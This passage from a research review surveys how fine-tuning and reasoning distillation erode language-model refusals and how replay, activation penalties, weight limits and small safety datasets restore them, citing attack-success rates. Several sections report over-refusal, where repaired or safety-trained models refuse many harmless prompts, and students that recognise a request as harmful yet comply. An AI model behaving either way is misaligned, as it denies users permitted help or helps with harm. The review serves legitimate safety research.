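This comes close to the experiment proposed in the opening section, in which variety changes while the number of presentations stays fixed. Every update included a batch of safety examples regardless of how many different ones there were, so the run with ten examples repeated them more often. Variety mattered a great deal when the model was trained to imitate refusals, but very little when it was trained to match its own earlier output probabilities. A likely reason is that each position in a refusal supplies only one correct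 token for imitation, but a full set of probabilities for matching. The training signal is therefore one of the reasons a small amount of safety data can be enough. Because the task data were harmful, this was a harsher test than training on mathematics or science traces would be.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, controlled both the old safety training and the replay. They first trained a Llama 2 base model on 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful requests with refusals, and then fine-tuned it on GSM8K. Attack success reached 66.0% without replay. With 250 stored safety examples, it was 0.5% when the model was trained to match its earlier scores and 0.2% with a method that trains on the stored responses. The two training signals produced similar results here, probably because the stored responses came from the data that had taught the model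 to refuse. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, the supplied responses came from outside the model, and the two signals led to very different behavior.

Alssum and colleagues also varied the number of safety examples, again with harmful examples making up a tenth of the task data. Attack success was 76.7% without replay. With matching, it was 3.5% with 50 safety examples, 2.4% with 150 and 2.3% with 250. Fifty examples, or 1% of the task data, gave nearly all of the benefit.

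Another method used no safety examples. It kept the model's internal state on the mathematics problems close to that of the model before fine-tuning, and attack success was only 2.7%. Evidently, a model can keep refusing without rehearsing safety examples if something else limits how much it changes. Accuracy on GSM8K was lower, at 20.4% compared with 24.8%. The method failed when harmful examples made up a fifth of the data, and attack success reached 55.6%.

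*GR-SAP* makes a similar comparison using text that the model wrote itself. The researchers had Llama 3 generate harmful requests and respond to them, then mixed these examples into five kinds of task training. The original model gave harmful responses to an average of 3.7% of test requests, and task training alone raised this to 6.3%. Replaying only the model's own safe responses lowered it to 5.0%. When the researchers also included requests that the model had answered unsafely, paired with refusals they had prompted it to write, the rate fell to 0.6%. Replaying safe responses therefore restored only part of the lost safety, while adding corrections made the model much safer than it had been originally, even though it wrote all the refusals itself. The evaluation did not measure over-refusal.

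The same paper includes a rare test with a model's original safety data, which the developers of OLMo 2 had published. OLMo 2 gave harmful responses to 0.6% of requests before task training and 0.95% afterward. Mixing the original safety data into task training kept the rate at 0.6%. The increase it prevented was small, but the result is what one would expect from rehearsal alone.

Including a constant share of safety data in training does not always preserve a model's safety. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama 2's chat version on five subjects in turn, with safety data from BeaverTails making up 10% of each training set. The model's safety score, which combines refusal, truthfulness and bias, fell from 91.4 to 50.9. Without the safety data, it fell to 24.9. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a slightly smaller share, 9.1%, and ended with attack success far below the original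 level. The most obvious difference between the two studies is the quality of the examples, since many BeaverTails responses are not refusals, but the measures and the number of subjects also differ.

The amount of new training also affects how much safety is lost, though perhaps not in proportion. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* trained a model on 1,000 safety examples and 9,000 ordinary ones, then fine-tuned it on between 1,000 and 10,000 general instructions without replay. Harmful responses increased slowly at first, then quickly, and leveled off at the largest amounts. If they level off similarly in reasoning distillation, the number of safety examples would not have to keep growing with the number of traces.

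### What this means for reasoning distillation

None of the distillation experiments in earlier sections trained a student to match the chat model it had been before distillation. Most used responses from another model or a fixed refusal. Lee and colleagues and Fu and colleagues had the student learn from a copy of itself, but that copy had already been distilled and was told to refuse. All of these methods teach refusals, whether or not the student has kept any of its old ones.

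A low attack success rate in these experiments therefore does not show that a model kept its old refusals. Yong and Bach's student, trained with 50 safety examples, answered about as few harmful requests as chat models do before distillation. Llama also ended near its original rate after training on supplied responses, but its refusals no longer depended on the direction that had controlled most of its earlier ones. The compliance score fell after mixing, but it would do so whether the refusals were old or new. The students that Xie and colleagues repaired look more like Mistral after training on supplied responses, because they resisted jailbreaks better than the original chat model and refused many more harmless XSTest prompts.

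Researchers could add the removal test to the distillation experiments by applying it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and to s1.1-7B trained with and without safety examples. If the retrained student's refusals depended on the same direction as the chat model's, that would be evidence that the original refusal mechanism had survived distillation. If they did not, that would suggest that the safety examples had created a new one.

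Matching the original model's scores is harder to apply to reasoning distillation. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models gave direct answers before and after fine-tuning, so the original model's scores applied to the same kind of text. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does not normally write a long trace before it refuses. It could score a trace written by another model, but those scores would be weak evidence of how it used to refuse. An experimenter could instead match its scores on direct refusals during distillation, then test the student with and without a trace. If the student kept refusing only when it answered directly, format shift would be the likely explanation. Long traces and updates to all the weights might also change a model in ways that matching on 500 short examples cannot prevent. The replay studies here do not test either factor on a student learning to reason.

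## Two controls: no safety examples, and no earlier safety training

Most of the experiments so far gave safety examples to students that had already learned to refuse. Two comparisons remain. The first is distillation without any safety examples. If some students keep refusing anyway, the loss must depend on something else about the training, not only on the absence of safety examples. The second is safety training for a model that never had any. If a few hundred examples teach such a model to refuse, then a distilled student's recovery after a few examples does not prove that they reactivated its earlier safety training.

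### Students that stay safe without safety examples

Some students lose no safety in ordinary distillation. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five chat models on between 10,000 and about 24,000 traces from AM-DeepSeek, a public collection of reasoning in mathematics, code and other subjects. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests. Harmful responses roughly doubled in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B but fell in the other three models. The harmful response rate fell from 7.0% to 6.3% and 4.7% in two runs of Qwen2.5-14B, from 12.7% to 5.0% in Gemma 3 4B, and from 34.0% to 30.7% in Ministral 3 3B.

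Some of these distillation runs were unsuccessful. Ministral's accuracy on GPQA fell from 41.5% to 19.0%, and Gemma's score on AIME 2024 fell by almost half. Qwen2.5-14B improved on GPQA, but it wrote a trace for only one of the 300 harmful requests and for none of the reasoning problems. It kept both its old answer format and its refusals, as the format-shift explanation would predict.

The two smaller Qwen students sometimes adopted the new format. The 3-billion-parameter student wrote a trace for 46% of the harmful requests and the 7-billion-parameter student for 60%. About 40% of the responses with a trace were harmful, compared with 2% and 4% of those without one. Two-thirds of the harmful traces mentioned safety or ethics before the student went on to help. The traces may not cause the harm, however, because a student might refuse the most obviously harmful requests immediately and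 write traces mainly for the rest.

### Penalizing movement away from refusal

Zhu and colleagues then tried to prevent the loss in the two students that had suffered it. They first found a safety direction in each original model by comparing its activations on refusals and on compliant answers to the same 520 harmful requests. During distillation, they ran every reasoning example through both the student and the original model and measured how far the student had moved along this direction:

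dₗ = (student's activation − original model's activation) · sₗ

loss = reasoning loss + γ × average of dₗ² over the chosen layers

Here sₗ is the safety direction at layer l, scaled to length 1, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The student never trains on a harmful request, so it gets no safety data, but the researchers still need harmful requests and refusals to find the direction.

The table compares the original models with students trained by plain distillation and with the penalty. All numbers are percentages.

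| Test | 3B, original | 3B, plain | 3B, penalty | 7B, original | 7B, plain | 7B, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, HEx-PHI | 10.0 | 20.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| Accuracy, SafetyBench | 69.1 | 57.9 | 69.6 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 79.4 |
| Accuracy, GPQA | 29.7 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 33.3 | 35.7 | 31.3 |
| Accuracy, AIME 2024 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| Accuracy, AIME 2025 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 10.4 | 7.5 | 9.6 |

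The penalty brought harmful responses back to about their original level. Its effect on reasoning is harder to judge, because plain distillation had barely improved reasoning. Both penalized students scored lower on GPQA than the original models.

The smaller student's score drops 11 points on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. The drop could reflect a loss of knowledge, but it could also come from the test's limit of 16 tokens per answer, since a student that starts a reasoning trace may reach the limit before it picks an option.

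A closer look at the responses weakens the main result. The penalty mostly stopped the 7B student from writing traces. The share of its responses to harmful requests that included a trace fell from 60% to 18%, but about 40% of the responses with a trace were still harmful. The 3B student wrote a trace every time. The judge counted 270 of its 300 responses as refusals, but only 89 of these were ordinary refusals. The other 181 were repetitive loops, 56 of which contained some harmful material.

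The result also depends on which layers the researchers penalize. Five middle layers were enough in the 7B student, and adding four more raised harmful responses from 11.3% to 19.3%. In the 3B student, penalizing seven layers barely helped because later layers still shifted, so the researchers extended the penalty to 14. They chose the layers partly with the HEx-PHI requests, which were also the final test. Across six values of γ, the 3B student's rate of harmful responses ranged from 7.7% to 18.0% in no clear order, so a single run is not very reliable.

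### Limiting how far the weights move

Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Slow Tuning and Low-Entropy Masking for Safe Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, used no harmful requests at all, even to set up their method. Their method, SLowED, has two parts. Slow tuning limits how far the weights can move in each epoch. If the total change exceeds a threshold τ, it shrinks the change to that size:

new weights = old weights + τ × (change / size of change)

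Low-entropy masking leaves out the half of the trace tokens that the student is already most certain about, so the student learns only from the less predictable parts of the teacher's reasoning.

The researchers trained three small student models on GPT-3.5's solutions to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They measured safety on 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, and measured reasoning on BIG-Bench Hard and other benchmarks. The table gives percentages.

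| Student | Training | Safe responses | Accuracy, BIG-Bench Hard | Accuracy, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 55.0 | 16.6 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Plain distillation | 16.3 | 64.5 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SLowED | 68.8 | 36.0 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 47.5 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Plain distillation | 27.5 | 47.1 | 29.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SLowED | 42.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 |
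| BLOOM-1.1B | None | 71.3 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| BLOOM-1.1B | Plain distillation | 45.0 | 52.1 | 24.2 |
| BLOOM-1.1B | SLowED | 66.3 | 24.1 | 25.2 |

SLowED kept safety near or above its original level. Its students did slightly better than plainly distilled ones on unfamiliar tasks but much worse on the tasks they had trained on.

Many of the safe responses were not refusals. All three students appear to be base models, without chat or safety training. When asked how to steal someone's identity, Qwen repeated a meaningless string both before and after SLowED. Llama also produced rambling, irrelevant text before and after. The safety classifier counted all of these responses as safe. Plain distillation may have made the students more harmful mainly by teaching them to write coherent answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether refusal can survive.

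It is also unclear whether smaller weight changes explain the result. After ten epochs, SLowED had moved Qwen's weights about a ninth as far as plain distillation had. It had moved Llama's weights 80% as far, yet Llama still stayed much safer than with plain distillation. Raising τ, which lets the weights move further, generally made Qwen safer, though its results also became more erratic.

### Changing the format of the training text

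The prompt-template study by Budathoki and colleagues also used no safety examples. Each student learned equally from reference answers and from a larger teacher's probabilities for every next token:

loss = 0.5 × error on reference answers + 0.5 × KL(teacher ‖ student)

The data were general instructions without reasoning traces. When tested with chat prompts, students trained on plain text stayed safer than those trained in chat format, as the opening section described. The researchers also tested the same students with plain-text prompts. The table gives attack success rates on SORRY-Bench, in percent, and ROUGE-L, a usefulness score that measures overlap with reference answers.

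| Student | Training format | Attack success, chat prompts | Attack success, plain prompts | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original model | 26.7 | 35.2 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Chat | 30.9 | 54.4 | 29.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Plain text | 27.4 | 50.6 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original model | 16.0 | 19.9 | 22.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Chat | 51.4 | 71.5 | 30.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Plain text | 19.2 | 41.0 | 23.6 |
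| Qwen2.5-3B | Original model | 36.3 | 44.9 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Chat | 41.0 | 54.1 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Plain text | 34.9 | 57.7 | 24.0 |

The students trained on plain text looked almost undamaged when tested with chat prompts, but with plain prompts their attack success rates were 13 to 21 points above those of the original models. Training on plain text therefore largely confined the damage to the format used in training. On HarmBench, the pattern was similar for Gemma and weaker for Qwen, but reversed for Llama, whose rate rose by 18 points with chat prompts and fell by 2 with plain ones.

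These results suggest that refusal depends partly on format, and that a test in one format can miss a loss of refusal in another. Similarly, a reasoning student could still refuse harmful requests when it answers without a trace but comply with them when it writes one.

Mixing the formats, with half of Gemma's examples in chat format, gave the model nearly all of the usefulness but still raised its attack success rate to 38.9%.

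The clearest example of safety surviving without safety data still comes from ordinary fine-tuning, where Alssum and colleagues kept a model's internal state on mathematics problems close to its earlier state. Matching the original model's outputs instead, as in the replay experiments, usually requires a set of harmful requests. The three distillation studies are weaker evidence. None of their students rehearsed refusal, yet some became much less safe and others did not, depending on the model and how the researchers trained it. A lack of rehearsal may therefore allow refusal to drift, but it does not determine whether it will.

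### Teaching refusal to models that never had it

The best-known dose experiment on models without safety training was done before reasoning distillation became common. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of Meta's first LLaMA model and a third model, Falcon, on 20,000 general instructions. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples with responses from GPT-3.5. In a manual check of responses to 50 malicious instructions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned without safety examples responded unsafely to 44.

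Harm began to fall with 100 safety examples, or 0.5% of the mixture, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. General ability hardly changed, with accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, at 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. But 2,000 examples, the largest amount, caused severe over-refusal. The model treated more than half of 50 harmless test prompts as dangerous.

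LLaMA, which had no earlier safety training, needed more safety examples than a distilled student, but not a larger share of them in its training data. Yong and Bach restored refusal in s1.1-7B with 50 examples, while LLaMA needed 500 to 1,000, or 10 to 20 times as many. The 50 examples made up 4.8% of a small mixture, and the 500 to 1,000 made up 2.4% to 4.8% of a larger one. The tests and kinds of training data also differ, so neither comparison settles which model needs more safety data. But a small share of safety data clearly can teach refusal as well as restore it.

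The same study weakens another argument that safety training survives distillation. Bianchi and colleagues asked the models for their opinions on hateful or controversial claims, then instructed them to write text supporting the same claims. Even the model without safety data tended to disagree with the claims when asked for its opinion, but it wrote the text when instructed to. A model can therefore show this gap between judgment and behavior without having had any safety training to lose. When a distilled student correctly classifies a request as harmful and answers it anyway, its ability to classify the request may not have come from safety training.

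The LLaMA models also generalized somewhat poorly from questions to instructions. Those trained on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on the same requests phrased as instructions.

### A recent model that started with almost no refusal

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* describes a more recent case, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on Brazilian Portuguese. Before safety training, the model refused about 1% to 3% of harmful requests. Afterward, it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

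The developers needed three rounds of safety training to reach this result. Expanding the harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 produced 1,539 refusal examples. In a small test, the resulting model refused all 16 harmful requests, but also half of the 34 harmless ones. Increasing the general data from 200 to 1,700 examples cut the refusal rate on harmless requests to 23.5%. Nearly doubling the examples of helpful answers to sensitive requests, including requests from people in crisis, cut it to 11.8%.

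They then varied the share of general data from 10% to 60% while keeping the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed. The table shows four of the six runs. The refusal shares follow from the numbers of examples.

| General data (%) | Refusals as share of mixture (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76 | 100 | 32.4 |
| 40 | 51 | 93.8 | 8.8 |
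| 50 | 42 | 87.5 | 5.9 |
| 60 | 34 | 93.8 | 11.8 |

This experiment separates the effect of the number of refusals in the training data from the effect of their share, which Yong and Bach's experiment could not do. As the share fell by more than half, the model still refused nearly all harmful requests but refused far fewer harmless ones. In this model, the share of refusals seems to affect over-refusal more than safety. But the measurements are coarse, because the test sets are small. With the 40% general data that the developers recommend, the model refused 15 of 16 harmful requests (93.8%) and 3 of 34 harmless ones (8.8%). They ran each mixture only once, so the small differences between 40%, 50% and 60% may be noise.

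Earlier attempts to teach the model refusal with preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, had failed. In one attempt, the previous version of the model learned to rank refusals above harmful answers almost perfectly in training, but then refused none of 16 new harmful requests. A failed repair therefore does not necessarily mean that a model lacks the relevant knowledge, because the training method may not get the model to use that knowledge in its responses.

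### Refusals in pretraining text

Even a model without safety training may have learned some safe behavior from pretraining. Pretraining text includes laws, moral arguments, people declining requests and, in recent years, conversations in which chatbots refuse. In one set of tests, base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. In two of the model families, chat training strengthened a refusal mechanism that the base model already had.

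Text written by chatbots is probably not the only source. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *base llms refuse too*, reports that Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when given a simple user-and-assistant prompt, even though its pretraining data, the Pile, predates ChatGPT. When the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request, although many of its refusals made little sense.

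Fine-tuning may not need to show a model which requests to refuse. Models trained only on responses, including refusals that explain the safety policy behind them, refuse unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on requests and responses together. The response-only models must use what they learned in pretraining to connect refusals with harmful requests.

So ten or 50 examples may work either because the student still has something from its earlier safety training or because it had already learned what harm and refusal are in pretraining. Both possibilities involve latent knowledge, but only the first would show that safety training survived distillation. The first LLaMA is a better control than a recent base model because its pretraining data predate ChatGPT, but those data still include ordinary human refusals.

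### Comparing equal doses

The most direct test would be to train two students on the same dose, with earlier safety training as the only difference between them. Pham and colleagues came close in ordinary fine-tuning, where the chat version of Llama 3 ended up less harmful than Llama 3 itself after the same dose. But we can't tell from a single dose whether the chat version learned more from the examples or was safer to begin with. In Microsoft's comparison of two Phi-4 starting points, the chat model had only a slight advantage after reasoning training.

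Repair experiments allow a rougher comparison. R1-7B started from a base model and s1.1-7B from a chat model, yet training on 1,000 STAR-1 examples raised both to average safety scores above 90%. The scores come from different studies, and DeepSeek's distillation data may have taught R1-7B some refusal, but there is no evidence here that a student needs earlier safety training for 1,000 examples to restore its safety.

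None of these studies compares both kinds of student across the same range of safety-data amounts. An experimenter could distill the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the same 1,000 s1 traces, add between 0 and 1,000 safety examples, and measure how often each version refuses harmful and harmless requests. If the chat version needed far fewer examples to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, the difference would show how much of its earlier safety training had survived. If the two versions had nearly the same refusal rates at every amount, pretraining and the new examples would be enough to explain the recovery.
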